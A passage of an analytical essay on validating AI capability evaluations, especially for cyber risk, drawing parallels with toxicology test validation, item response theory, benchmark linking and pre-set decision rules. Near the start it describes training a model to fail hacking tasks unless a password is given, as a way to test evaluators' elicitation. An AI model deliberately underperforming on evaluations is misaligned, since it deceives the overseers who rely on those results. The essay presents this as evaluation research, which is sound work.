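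The pair is far from ideal because the extra training covered more than hacking. The evidence for the doubling also comes from benchmarks, so using it to validate a benchmark would be partly circular.

Researchers could make a cleaner pair by training one copy of an open model to exploit a particular kind of memory fault and giving another copy the same amount of training in unrelated programming. They would then have a reason, independent of the evaluation, to expect the two copies to differ. They would still have to confirm that the training had worked, for example by trying both copies on real programs that contain the fault.

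A variation would test elicitation. Researchers could train a model to fail at hacking tasks unless its prompt contains a password, and then give it to evaluators who don't know the password. If the model solves 60 percent of the tasks with the password and the evaluators get it to solve 45 percent without it, their methods miss a quarter of the tasks it can solve.

Such models have limits as references. A model that has learned to fail on cue may respond to prompts differently from one that is merely hard to use, so a method that finds the hidden skill in the first may still miss skills in other models. The trained skills would also be narrow, and a model deliberately trained to be dangerous would be risky to send to other institutes.

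### Tasks that people have timed

Evaluators can also start from tasks of known difficulty. Human experts attempt each task, and the evaluators record how long they take or how many succeed. AISI's time horizons use this kind of calibration. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) compares it to the Lexile Framework for reading, which ties a test score with no natural unit to something people can interpret. A policymaker may not know what a score of 150 means but can understand "a task that takes an expert four hours".

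Human attempts also show whether a task can be solved at all. An expert who tried every task in the third joint testing exercise would probably have found the one whose download was unreachable. People can check tasks this way even when no AI model can yet do them, which gives tasks an important advantage over models as references. In *FrontierCS 2*, the strongest agent passes the median task only about half the time, so better models could still score higher on many tasks.

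But a human baseline depends on who provides it. A specialist in browser security may need an hour for a task that takes another professional a week, so the evaluator has to specify which kind of expert sets the baseline. Human completion times also don't show whether a verdict of "dangerous" is correct.

### Linking an old test to a new one

When an evaluation becomes too easy or its answers leak, evaluators have to replace it, and they need some way to compare results from before and after. Schools have the same problem when students sit different exams in different years. Their solution is *item response theory*, a set of statistical methods for estimating people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form, the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty:

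P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. The chance of success is 50 percent when the two are equal, 73 percent when ability is one unit above difficulty, and 27 percent when it is one unit below.

Suppose, for simplicity, that all the tasks in a test are equally hard, and call the old test's difficulty 0. A stored model solves 73 percent of the old test, so its ability is 1. It solves only 27 percent of the new test, so the new test's difficulty is 2, one unit above the model's ability. A new model then solves 50 percent of the new test, so its ability is also 2. It never took the old test, but the formula predicts it would have solved 88 percent.

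| | Old test (difficulty 0) | New test (difficulty 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Stored model (ability 1) | 73% | 27% |
| New model (ability 2) | 88%, predicted | 50% |

Someone who compared only the new model's 50 percent with the stored model's 73 percent would think that the new model was weaker.

The calculation depends heavily on the stored model's result on the new test. If a faulty tool lowered that result from 38 to 27 percent, the new test's true difficulty and the new model's true ability are both 1.5. Running the new model again would not reveal the mistake. Errors also build up if evaluators link each test only to the one before it. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.2, a chain of nine links has a standard error of 0.6, which is enough to move a predicted score of 50 percent to 35 or 65 percent.

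A model that solves nearly every task is a poor link. On a test of 100 equally hard tasks, going from 98 to 99 successes raises the estimated ability by 0.7 units, while going from 50 to 51 raises it by only 0.04. A single lucky attempt can therefore badly distort the scale near the top or the bottom.

### The Rosetta Stone and its successors

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this idea to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Most of the researchers worked at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, and two were at Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. Their formula gives the expected score of a model on a whole benchmark:

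score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped function from the simpler formula. The slope, α, is large if a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score. A computer finds the values that best fit the known scores. The 1,324 known scores cover fewer than one in five of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, so the method has to fill many gaps. To keep enough overlap, Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

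On their scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The fitted values explained an average of 71 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. Both percentages measure how well the scale fits the scores used to build it, and fitting those scores is easier than predicting new ones.

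The scale passed a harder check against time horizons. Ho and colleagues estimated the relationship between capability and time horizon from about 60 percent of the models that had both measures, then tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and one extra unit of capability corresponded to tasks about 40 times as long.

The method has known weaknesses. It probably makes the newest benchmarks look harder than they are, because few models do well on them yet. Splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight without adding information. The scale also reduces each model to one number, so it can't show that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that required interpreting images.

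Epoch AI has since turned the method into a regularly updated index. In November 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) announced a new version with better estimates of uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 percent to be included, which helps avoid the problem with links near the top and bottom. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty can differ greatly in slope. A model would need about 13 more index points to go from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI, but about 35 more on WeirdML.

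Fixing the scale with two models makes other scores sensitive to errors in the estimated distance between those two. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the two fixed models are only 20 points apart. If the estimated distance between the fixed models is off by 10 percent, Fable's score is off by more than four points. Both fixed models are also closed, so their developers could withdraw them.

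Other researchers fix the scale with tests instead of models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI service prices, first fits ten benchmarks that many models have taken, so that newer benchmarks with few results can't distort the scale. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) drops questions that the three strongest reference models all answer correctly, but keeps the original difficulty estimates for the rest so that scores remain comparable.

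Linking benchmarks requires enough overlap between them. According to *Epoch AI*, a web page of notes on the organisation, Anthropic has its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's because too few results connect these benchmarks to the public ones.

### Linking cyber evaluations

Two organisations have applied the method to hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead. The two models had looked similar on several earlier benchmarks because both scored near the maximum, but adding harder benchmarks to the scale revealed a gap between them.

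Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a flaw it already knows about. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so the index is much weaker evidence of that skill. Some scores allow one attempt per task, and others count a success in any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts. This difference does little harm if every model gets the same number of attempts on a given benchmark, since extra attempts just make the benchmark easier. But the resulting scale mixes what a model usually does with what it can do occasionally.

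CAISI keeps a separate scale for cyber capability and uses the simpler formula, in which each task has a difficulty. On its scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has a 50 percent chance of completing a task, a model 400 points higher has a 91 percent chance. CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

The same assessment shows that a single cyber score can hide how much the gap between two models varies from test to test. On ExploitBench, where models write exploits for the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. On CTF-Archive, a set of difficult hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5 percent and Mythos Preview 65.6. If all the tasks in each set were equally hard, Mythos would be about 115 points ahead on the first and 40 points behind on the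 second. GPT-5.5's lead on the puzzles is within the margin of error, but the difference between the two gaps is much too large to be due to chance. An evaluator who replaced one of these tests with the other would change what the score measures, however carefully the two were linked.

Item response theory also assumes that, among models of equal ability, success on one task is unrelated to success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this assumption is doubtful for some AI benchmarks. If ten puzzles depend on the same trick, a model that knows the trick gets all ten right, and the scale counts one piece of evidence ten times.

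Even a perfect scale would only rank models and measure how far apart they are. It would not show which point on the scale corresponds to a serious attack. To find that point, evaluators need many models with known abilities.

### How many known models are enough?

Suppose an evaluation classifies ten reference models and gets all ten right. A test with a true accuracy of p gets n out of n right with probability pⁿ. The lowest accuracy that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one that would produce it 5 percent of the time:

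pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

For ten models this gives a lower bound of 74 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

| Result | Lower bound on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4 out of 4 | 47% |
| 6 out of 6 | 61% |
| 10 out of 10 | 74% |
| 29 out of 30 | 85% |
| 30 out of 30 | 90% |
| 59 out of 59 | 95% |

The requirement applies separately to sensitivity and specificity. To show that an evaluation detects at least 90 percent of dangerous models, evaluators would need to test it on about thirty known dangerous models without a mistake. Eurofins's perfect result with six sensitisers and four non-sensitisers would support only a sensitivity of at least 61 percent and a specificity of at least 47 percent. That was enough for Eurofins, which only had to show that it could run a test whose accuracy others had already estimated.

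Related models count for less than independent ones. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, and many other models share training data or learned partly from another model's outputs. If an evaluation classifies one of them correctly, it will probably classify its relatives correctly for the same reason. Survey researchers have a rough correction for this:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of models in each family, and ρ is how strongly results within a family are correlated, from 0 to 1. Thirty models from six families of five, with a correlation of 0.5, count as only ten independent models. A perfect score on all thirty would support a lower bound of about 74 percent instead of 90. Toxicologists reduce this problem by choosing chemicals with different structures, but AI evaluators have less choice because only a few companies train the strongest models from scratch.

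The bound also holds only for models like those in the sample, which next year's may not be.

### The reference that nobody has

None of these substitutes provides a model independently known to have a dangerous capability greater than any yet seen, because once someone has established that a model has such a capability, the capability has been seen.

Evaluators can imitate such a model to some extent. They could give a current model part of the solution to each hard task, or let a human expert take over when it gets stuck, and check that the evaluation registers the higher performance. This would show that the tasks and the grader work at that level, but not how a stronger model would behave without help, since the stronger model might solve a task in a way that neither the expert nor the task's author had considered.

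Evaluators could also test their methods on past models. They would use models released up to a certain date to fix an evaluation and its predictions, then apply both to later models. Ho and colleagues did something similar with their scale. When they extended the trend from September 2024, they slightly underestimated the next year's models, probably because developers had begun training models to reason at length before answering. The error was small, but they chose that date because they knew this change came just after it, and evaluators don't know when the next such change will come.

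Developers could make future checks easier by keeping a secure, unchanged copy of every leading model, including its scaffold and settings. If later evidence shows what one of these models could do, evaluators can add it to their references. By then it will probably be weaker than the newest models, but it would give evaluators a known positive case, which they now lack.

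## What can replace a locked protocol?

AI evaluators can lock the method for choosing an evaluation's settings and still let the settings differ between models. When they change the evaluation itself, they can run the old and new versions on the same models to see how the change affects the scores. Toxicologists already do something similar, because their protocols are less rigid and their tests change more often than the word "locked" suggests.

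### Why toxicologists stop changing the protocol

Developers of toxicity tests change a protocol many times before a ring trial, then keep it fixed until the trial ends. In the US EPA's outline of the OECD process, developers first optimise the test and standardise its written procedures, then check whether other laboratories can run it. The full study in several laboratories comes after that check.

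If a laboratory changed its procedure halfway through a trial, the manager couldn't tell whether two laboratories disagreed because the test was unreliable or because they had run different tests. Freezing the protocol also stops anyone from adjusting a test to suit the results, as the managers of the Epi2SensA study did.

A locked protocol can still leave choices open if it includes rules for making them, as with the optional third run in KeratinoSens and the choice of solvent in the DPRA. Two chemicals may therefore be tested differently under the same protocol.

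### How a validated test changes

Toxicologists can revise a test's official guideline. Jacobs and colleagues explain that a member country submits a proposal, which the OECD's national coordinators must approve. A revision may add a new measurement or widen the range of chemicals the test covers. In July 2026, according to Slankster-Schmierer, the OECD updated its guideline on combined tests for skin sensitisation to include a statistical model that estimates a dose. Risk assessors can use that dose as a starting point for calculating a safe level of exposure.

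A developer can also treat an altered test as a "me-too" method and check it against performance standards. OECD's *Performance Standards for Assessment of Proposed Similar or Modified In Vitro Skin Sensitisation* covers tests like KeratinoSens. Such standards specify a test's essential components and the performance it must reach. OECD reviewers assessing Epi2SensA compared it with the essential components of the original test, and also examined its biological relevance, its protocol and how the validation study was conducted.

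A shortcut through performance standards is not always quick, as the history of α-Sens, the serum-free relative of KeratinoSens, shows. *α-Sens* (2020) explains that the test was originally developed because KeratinoSens and a similar test both needed a separate experiment on cell survival to choose the concentrations for the main test. An international panel assessed the serum-free version in 2025, and OECD's *Peer Review Report of the Alpha-Sens® Test Method Validation Study* (2026) supported adding it to the guideline. The OECD added it in July 2026, six years after the first paper, though some of that time went into development rather than validation.

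A test's protocol doesn't cover much of what can go wrong in a laboratory. In December 2025 the OECD published *Guidance Document on Good In Vitro Method Practices (GIVIMP), Second Edition*, which covers ten aspects of laboratory work, including staff responsibilities, equipment, materials, written procedures and storage of records. The new edition modestly updates the 2018 original and adds some material on the ethics of using human serum. Such guidance gives laboratories a common standard of practice even when their tests differ, and AI evaluators could have a similar standard long before they agree on a protocol.

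### Same settings or best settings?

AI evaluators have a harder choice. Using the same settings for every model can understate some models' capabilities, but tuning the settings for each model makes the results depend partly on the evaluator's skill.

NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, resolves part of this dilemma in its July 2026 guidance by separating how a model produces its answers from how the evaluator grades them. Grading should always be the same for every model. How strictly to standardise the rest depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An evaluator who wants to know whether a particular prompt works better for one model than another should hold the prompt constant, but one who wants to know what a model can do has to find conditions that suit that model.

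This is sensible, and it means evaluators can lock the grader even when they can't lock the scaffold. But it doesn't specify how much effort they should put into finding suitable conditions. One team might spend a day on prompts and another a month, and both could say they elicited the model's best performance while reporting very different scores.

### Locking the search

Evaluators could instead fix the procedure and budget for choosing settings. The fixed list and budget are a proposal, and the later steps below follow guidance from NAAIMES.

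1. Before testing a new model, the evaluator lists the settings that may change, such as the prompt, tools and token limit, and the alternatives to try.
2. The evaluator sets a limit on staff hours and computing costs, and a rule for choosing the winning settings.
3. The evaluator divides the tasks into some for tuning and others for the final test.
4. The team searches for good settings on the tuning tasks and records everything it tries, including what it discards.
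5. The team runs the winning settings on the final tasks and reports that score.

The separate tasks matter because the best score among many settings is partly luck. Suppose that a model has a 50 percent chance of solving each of 40 tasks, whichever of ten prompts it gets. The highest of the ten scores will be about 62 percent on average, so an evaluator who reports it will overstate the model's success rate by about 12 points. On fresh tasks, the same prompt would score about 50 percent.

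NAAIMES calls failing to separate tuning from testing one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using two to five tasks for informal exploration, 70 to 80 percent of the tasks for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent for the final test, though it says the number of tasks in each set matters more than the percentage.

That caveat is especially important for cyber evaluations. A quarter of AISI's 95 narrow tasks is only 24, and a score of 50 percent on 24 tasks has a standard error of about ten percentage points. An evaluator with only a few simulated networks has even less to divide. It may be better to tune on public hacking puzzles, which are plentiful, and keep all the realistic tasks for the final test. But settings that suit short puzzles may not suit long attacks, so the tuning set should probably include at least one long task.

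### What counts as an equal budget?

Even a fixed budget can favour one model over another, depending on the units used to set it. Suppose an evaluator allows $1,000 per task. Model A costs $5 per attempt and succeeds 1 percent of the time, while Model B costs $50 per attempt and succeeds 5 percent of the time.

| Budget | Model A succeeds at least once | Model B succeeds at least once |
|---|---|---|
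| 20 attempts each | 18% | 64% |
| $1,000 each (200 attempts for A, 20 for B) | 87% | 64% |

Model A looks less dangerous when the models get equal numbers of attempts and more dangerous when they get equal amounts of money. Money is the better unit if the attacker can try repeatedly on a private copy of the software, and attempts are better if each failure risks detection. The evaluator should therefore choose the unit based on the attack, before seeing which one gives the more convenient answer.

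The budget can vary from case to case. UK AISI reports that France's evaluation institute advises working out which results would change a decision, then beginning with light tests. If a model exceeds a threshold with ordinary settings, and the success is genuine, more elicitation won't change the verdict. A model that scores just below the threshold deserves much more effort. An evaluator could write this into the plan, for example by tripling the search budget for any model within ten points of the threshold.

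A fixed search won't eliminate the effect of evaluator skill, because somebody has to write the list of alternatives. NAAIMES allows evaluators to use a language model to improve prompts, and using the same version each time would make the search easier to repeat. But that language model might write better prompts for some of the tested models than for others. Two teams could measure how much skill still matters by independently following the same plan for the same model. If one gets 45 percent and the other 60, the plan leaves too many choices to the evaluators.

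### Reporting two scores

An evaluator can also report a standard run beside a best-effort run. The standard run uses identical settings for every model, and the best-effort run uses the settings that the search found. These hypothetical results show why both are useful.

| | Standard run | Best-effort run |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 40% | 52% |
| New model | 44% | 70% |

The best-effort run suggests that the new model is much more capable but needs different settings to show it. Someone who saw only the standard run would conclude that little had changed in a year. The gap between the two runs grew from 12 points to 26, which is also a sign that the standard settings are out of date.

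The best-effort score matters more for a decision about safeguards. But it reflects only what one team achieved with a limited budget, so a low score can't prove that a determined attacker would fail. Another institute can repeat the standard run exactly, so a large difference between their results would point to a fault in somebody's set-up. The drawback of using both is having to run the evaluation twice.

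### Keeping track of versions

All of this depends on knowing which version of an evaluation produced a score. NAAIMES recommends three-part version numbers, such as v1.0.0, like those software developers use. A change to the first number marks a significant design change, the second an addition or adjustment, and the third a bug fix. Evaluators should also record the exact version of the code, the model, the company that served it, and all the settings.

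The weakness of this system is that the size of a code change is a poor guide to its effect on scores. When Singapore's team corrected its code in the network's first joint exercise, its score on school mathematics problems rose by more than six points. A developer might well label such corrections bug fixes, the least important kind of change, but comparing scores from before and after them would still be badly misleading.

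Evaluators therefore need a version number for each component (tasks, scaffold, grader and settings) and some evidence of what each change did. A grader that is itself an AI model needs particular care, because a company can update the model without changing its name, which changes the evaluation even if the evaluation's code stays the same.

### Running old and new versions side by side

A bridging study provides this evidence. The evaluator runs the old and new versions of an evaluation on the same models, preferably stored ones that can't change between runs. For example, an evaluator who replaces the scaffold in a hacking evaluation might test five models with both versions.

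| Model | Old version | New version | Change | New score minus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 29% | +9 | 19% |
| B | 32% | 43% | +11 | 33% |
| C | 45% | 54% | +9 | 44% |
| D | 58% | 60% | +2 | 50% |
| E | 52% | 71% | +19 | 61% |

The mean shift is 10 points. Subtracting 10 from the new scores of Models A, B and C gives almost exactly their old scores, but this doesn't work for D and E. D was 6 points ahead of E on the old version and is 11 points behind on the new one. Subtracting the same number from every score can't change their order, so no correction of this kind can restore the old ranking.

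The correction could also change a decision. If the old threshold was 60 percent, adding the mean shift raises it to 70 percent. Model E was well below the old threshold and is now just above the new one, although the model hasn't changed.

The average shift is also much better known than the shift for any one model. With these five results, the 95 percent confidence interval for the mean shift is about 2 to 18 points. But if a sixth model scores 65 percent on the new version, the best estimate of its old score is 55, and the range that would cover 95 percent of such models runs from about 36 to 74. This assumes that the shifts roughly follow a bell curve, which five models are too few to confirm. An evaluator who reports a converted score of 55 without that range greatly overstates how precisely the old score is known.

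Some of the disagreement could be due to chance. If each score comes from one run, and the standard deviation between runs is three points, chance would produce shifts as far apart as 2 and 19 in about 4 percent of such studies. Running each model four times on each version would make chance a much less likely explanation, but would take 40 runs.

If the reversal is real, someone has to read the records of what D and E did. The new scaffold may give E a tool it always needed, in which case the old version understated E's ability and the new score is more relevant. Or E may have used a shortcut in the new version, and the evaluator should remove it. Until the evaluator knows which happened, they should treat the new version as a separate evaluation with its own threshold and leave the old scores unconverted.

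The choice of models affects what a bridging study can find. With only A, B and C, the study would have shown a nearly constant shift and missed the problem. The set should include models from different developers, and some close to the threshold. Evaluators also have to do the study while they can still run the old version and the old models.

### Deciding in advance which changes matter

Running a full bridging study for every corrected typo would be wasteful, but an evaluator who decides case by case may be tempted to skip inconvenient ones. The US Food and Drug Administration addresses this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without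 a new application for each one.

Kopańska and Hartung propose something similar for toxicology. A test's developer would submit a plan that lists permitted updates, the events that require revalidation, the test sets used to monitor performance, and how often to report. A plan for a cyber evaluation might look like this.

| Change | What the evaluator does before using the new version |
|---|---|
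| Correct a wrong file name in one task | Rerun that task on the stored models |
| Replace the grader | Regrade stored records and check a sample against human judgement |
| Raise the token limit or replace the scaffold | Run a bridging study |
| Replace leaked tasks with new ones | Run a bridging study and check that the tasks cover the same skills |
| Use the scores for a different decision | Validate the evaluation again for that use |

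Regrading doesn't require running the models again, but it is possible only if the evaluator kept the full records, as NAAIMES recommends. The last row follows from the OECD's principle that a test is valid only for a particular purpose. It involves no change to the software, and evaluators could easily overlook it.

AI evaluators have less reason to follow a plan than medical device manufacturers do. A manufacturer needs the agency's permission to sell its device, but usually nobody has the authority to reject an AI evaluator's new version of a test. Publishing the plan in advance would help, since outsiders could see when the evaluator departed from it.

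### What the official guidance asks for

The main American text on running AI evaluations is a draft of voluntary practices from NIST, the US standards institute that includes CAISI. NIST announced the draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It covers how to define objectives, choose and run benchmarks, and analyse and report the results. NIST asked for comments by 31 March 2026 and does not appear to have published a final version.

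In February the network published its members' points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and should match the settings to the purpose, whether that is measuring a model's best performance or its expected performance in real use. They also want evaluators to report what elicitation they carried out. They had not agreed which elicitation work to prioritise when money is short. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus preliminary.

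| Text | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's benchmark guidance, January 2026 | Draft | Objectives, running evaluations, reporting |
| The network's consensus areas, February 2026 | Preliminary | Repeatable methods, settings that fit the purpose |
| The network's guidance, July 2026 | Complete | Consistent grading, separate tuning tasks, version numbers, full records |

Although the July guidance is complete, it repeatedly refers readers to NIST's draft for details, so part of what it recommends could still change. The closest thing in the guidance to a locked protocol is preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments before they get access to the model. The glossary describes this as best practice. But while the guidance recommends labeling new versions of an evaluation, it doesn't recommend running the old and new versions on the same models.

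The biggest omission concerns agents. The July guidance says many of its practices apply to them but leaves scaffolds and test environments to other texts, including NIST's draft. These are the hardest parts of a cyber evaluation to standardise. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another draft on 24 November, about measuring how much AI helps people, with comments open until 22 February.

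### Validation that never finishes

Kopańska and Hartung want toxicologists to go further and treat validation as a continuous process. They argue that traditional validation fixes a test at one point in time while the technology keeps changing, and that a process that can take a decade is too slow to keep up with thousands of chemicals. They propose counting a test as validated for a stated use when it meets preset criteria in five areas. The right-hand column below lists possible equivalents for a cyber evaluation.

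| Area | Example from Kopańska and Hartung | Possible equivalent for a cyber evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Technical reliability | An intraclass correlation of at least 0.75 for the main readings | Stored models get nearly the same score each time |
| Biological relevance | Evidence that the test reflects a known mechanism of harm | Tasks cover the important parts of an attack |
| Predictive performance | Sensitivity and specificity of at least 80 percent on outside data | Verdicts match what models enable people to do |
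| Uncertainty and range of application | At least 90 percent of the intended chemicals fall within range | The new model resembles those already checked |
| Data integrity | At least 95 percent of the required descriptive data are complete | Full records with every version number |

The numbers are only illustrations, and Kopańska and Hartung say the right ones depend on what is at stake. AI evaluators could meet the first and last criteria now. They are far from meeting the third, because showing a sensitivity of at least 80 percent with 95 percent confidence would take at least 14 models known to be dangerous, even if the evaluation detected every one.

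Certain events would then trigger a new review, such as a drop of more than five percentage points on a fixed set of test items, a shift in the kind of items people submit, a change to the code, or a new use. Kopańska and Hartung also imagine AI programs that monitor a test's performance and suggest updates, though they want people to supervise them under rules agreed beforehand.

Each change to a test makes its validation study a little less informative about the version in use, because the study measured how an earlier version performed. If every small change has a 5 percent chance of damaging the test unnoticed, ten changes have about a 40 percent chance of doing so at least once. Kopańska and Hartung partly address this problem with version control and a record of every change, but such a record doesn't establish that the test still works.

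Their triggers would catch some of the damage, depending on how evaluators use them. Suppose an evaluator checks a stored model once a month and compares its score with a single earlier run. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of three points, the score will appear to drop by more than five points about 12 percent of the time even when the test hasn't changed, causing more than one false alarm a year. Averaging four runs each time reduces the false alarm rate to about 1 percent. The evaluator also has to compare each version of the test with the original. Four changes that each lower the score by four points would never set off the alarm if each version were compared only with the previous one, but together they lower the score by 16 points.

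Monitoring stored models also can't reveal every loss of relevance. If a new model finds a shortcut that older models can't use, the older models' scores stay the same. To catch this, the evaluator needs another check, such as reading a sample of records whenever a model scores higher than any before it.

Validating a frozen test can take less than a decade. Jacobs and colleagues report that the kDPRA, the version of the DPRA that measures reaction speed, took only three years from validation to adoption, including its ring trial. That is fast for toxicology but far too slow for AI, because dozens of new models would appear before the test was ready. Some form of continuous validation therefore seems unavoidable for AI evaluations.

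How much a test can acceptably change depends on its use. Kopańska and Hartung cite an earlier proposal for "rolling" validation, in which scientists keep refining a test while they use it, but that proposal concerned tests used only to choose which chemicals to study first. A mistake in such a test usually just wastes time. Evaluators could update a quick screen of new models just as freely. For an evaluation used to decide whether a model needs safeguards, they could freeze each version for perhaps six months, collect proposed changes, and release them together after a bridging study. They would give every model released in that period the same standard run, along with a best-effort run. If someone found a serious fault during that period, evaluators could correct it immediately and report the scores from both versions.

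## What can replace a prediction model?

AI evaluators could replace a prediction model with a written rule, set before testing starts, that defines which scores require safeguards, which clear a model until the next test, and which are inconclusive. They can already work out much of this rule, including a margin for error and for models' progress between tests, but they can't yet work out the score at which a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's recent handling of its own threshold shows how much this leaves to judgement.

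### Readings close to the line

In the KeratinoSens test, a chemical that raises light output 1.49-fold and one that raises it 1.51-fold fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, although repeating the test could easily swap them. OECD's *Impact of borderline results on the performances of the 2o3 Defined Approach* (2026) addresses this by putting a borderline range around the cut-off of each of three skin sensitisation tests. One of the three, the h-CLAT, measures the proteins CD86 and CD54 on the surface of cells that stand in for dendritic cells.

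| Test | Reading | Cut-off for a positive | Borderline range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPRA | Average share of the protein fragments used up | 6.38% | 4.95–8.32% |
| KeratinoSens | Increase in light | 1.5-fold | 1.35–1.67-fold |
| h-CLAT | CD86, compared with control cells | 150% | 122–184% |
| h-CLAT | CD54, compared with control cells | 200% | 157–255% |

The analysts calculated the ranges from the tests' validation studies. For each laboratory, they took the chemicals with at least three runs and measured how far a typical run fell from the middle one. They pooled these distances on a logarithmic scale and averaged the results across laboratories. Equal distances on that scale are equal ratios, so the range covers readings within a factor of about 1.11 of the cut-off for KeratinoSens and about 1.3 for the DPRA.

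An older DPRA range, from 3 to 10 percent, had no such basis, which shows that official numbers can be arbitrary too. The analysts asked the OECD, EURL ECVAM and the test's developer where the range came from, but its origin remained unclear. Its lower end is also close to the instrument's noise. In 244 runs at the chemical company BASF, control samples lost an average of 4.3 percent of one fragment with no test chemical present. Laboratories still use the older range to decide when to repeat a run, which does little harm.

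AI evaluators could copy this method almost unchanged. Several institutes would run the same stored models repeatedly, and the spread of the scores would set the width of the borderline range around any cut-off. They could do this before anyone had agreed on a cut-off.

### Two out of three

OECD Guideline 497 combines the three tests in what toxicologists call a *defined approach*. *Defined Approaches to Skin Sensitisation and the integration of in silico models* (Macmillan and Chilton, 2021) describes this as a set of information sources used in a specific combination and interpreted by a fixed procedure. Here the procedure is a majority vote. A laboratory runs any two of the tests, then runs the third if the first two disagree or either result is borderline. If two clear results agree, they determine the outcome. Otherwise, the outcome is inconclusive.

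The OECD gives these figures for the vote.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the mouse test, all 168 chemicals | 74% | 85% | 79% |
| Against the mouse test, 134 conclusive results | 82% | 85% | 84% |
| Against human data, all 65 chemicals | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| Against human data, 55 conclusive results | 89% | 88% | 88% |

Leaving out the inconclusive results improves the figures, but it leaves 34 of the 168 chemicals, or 20 percent, without an answer. The plain majority vote would have misclassified many of these. It missed 35 chemicals that were sensitisers in mice, and 16 of them had at least one borderline result, including all three of the strong sensitisers it missed.

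These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the expert group chose between the old and new DPRA ranges, and between two ways of treating borderline results, after analysts had shown it how the options performed. The widths of the ranges came from repeatability data, so nobody could tune them directly for accuracy. The human specificity of 88 percent is also fragile, because it represents seven out of only eight non-sensitisers.

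Judged against the mouse test, the DPRA detects 70 percent of sensitisers, KeratinoSens 71 percent and the h-CLAT 81 percent. A majority vote of the three detects only 74 percent. It would detect about 83 percent if their misses were independent, so the tests must tend to miss the same chemicals. Some of these may not be real misses, since the mouse test seems to give false positives for fat-soluble chemicals.

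A majority vote would also work badly for some cyber evaluations. Suppose an evaluator combines a set of puzzles, a simulated network and a test of exploit writing. A model that excels only at writing exploits would get two negatives and one positive, so the vote would rate it negative, although it could greatly help a skilled criminal. An evaluator worried about this could treat a single positive as enough, but that would produce more false alarms. If the same rule were applied to the three skin tests, and their errors were independent, it would detect about 98 percent of sensitisers but clear only about 40 percent of harmless chemicals.

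### Why the rule comes first

In a ring trial, the manager fixes the prediction model before anyone learns which chemicals the code numbers stand for, because a cut-off chosen afterwards can make a useless test look informative.

Suppose a test gives random readings, and a laboratory uses it on ten sensitisers and ten non-sensitisers. With a cut-off fixed in advance, the test will be right about half the time on average. If the laboratory picks the cut-off that best separates the two groups after seeing the answers, the test will appear right about 62 percent of the time, or about 65 percent with five chemicals of each kind. Adjusting other rules too, such as which runs to discard, would raise the figure further.

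An AI developer faces an even simpler temptation, because it usually cares about one particular model. If that model scores 58 percent on a hacking evaluation, a developer that wants to release it can find reasons to set the danger threshold at 60. The reasons may be good, but nobody can tell whether the developer would have found them as persuasive if the model had scored 62.

### A threshold with a number but no rule

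Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research contains a number, but applying it takes judgment. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" its models to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. For the second, it must also be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

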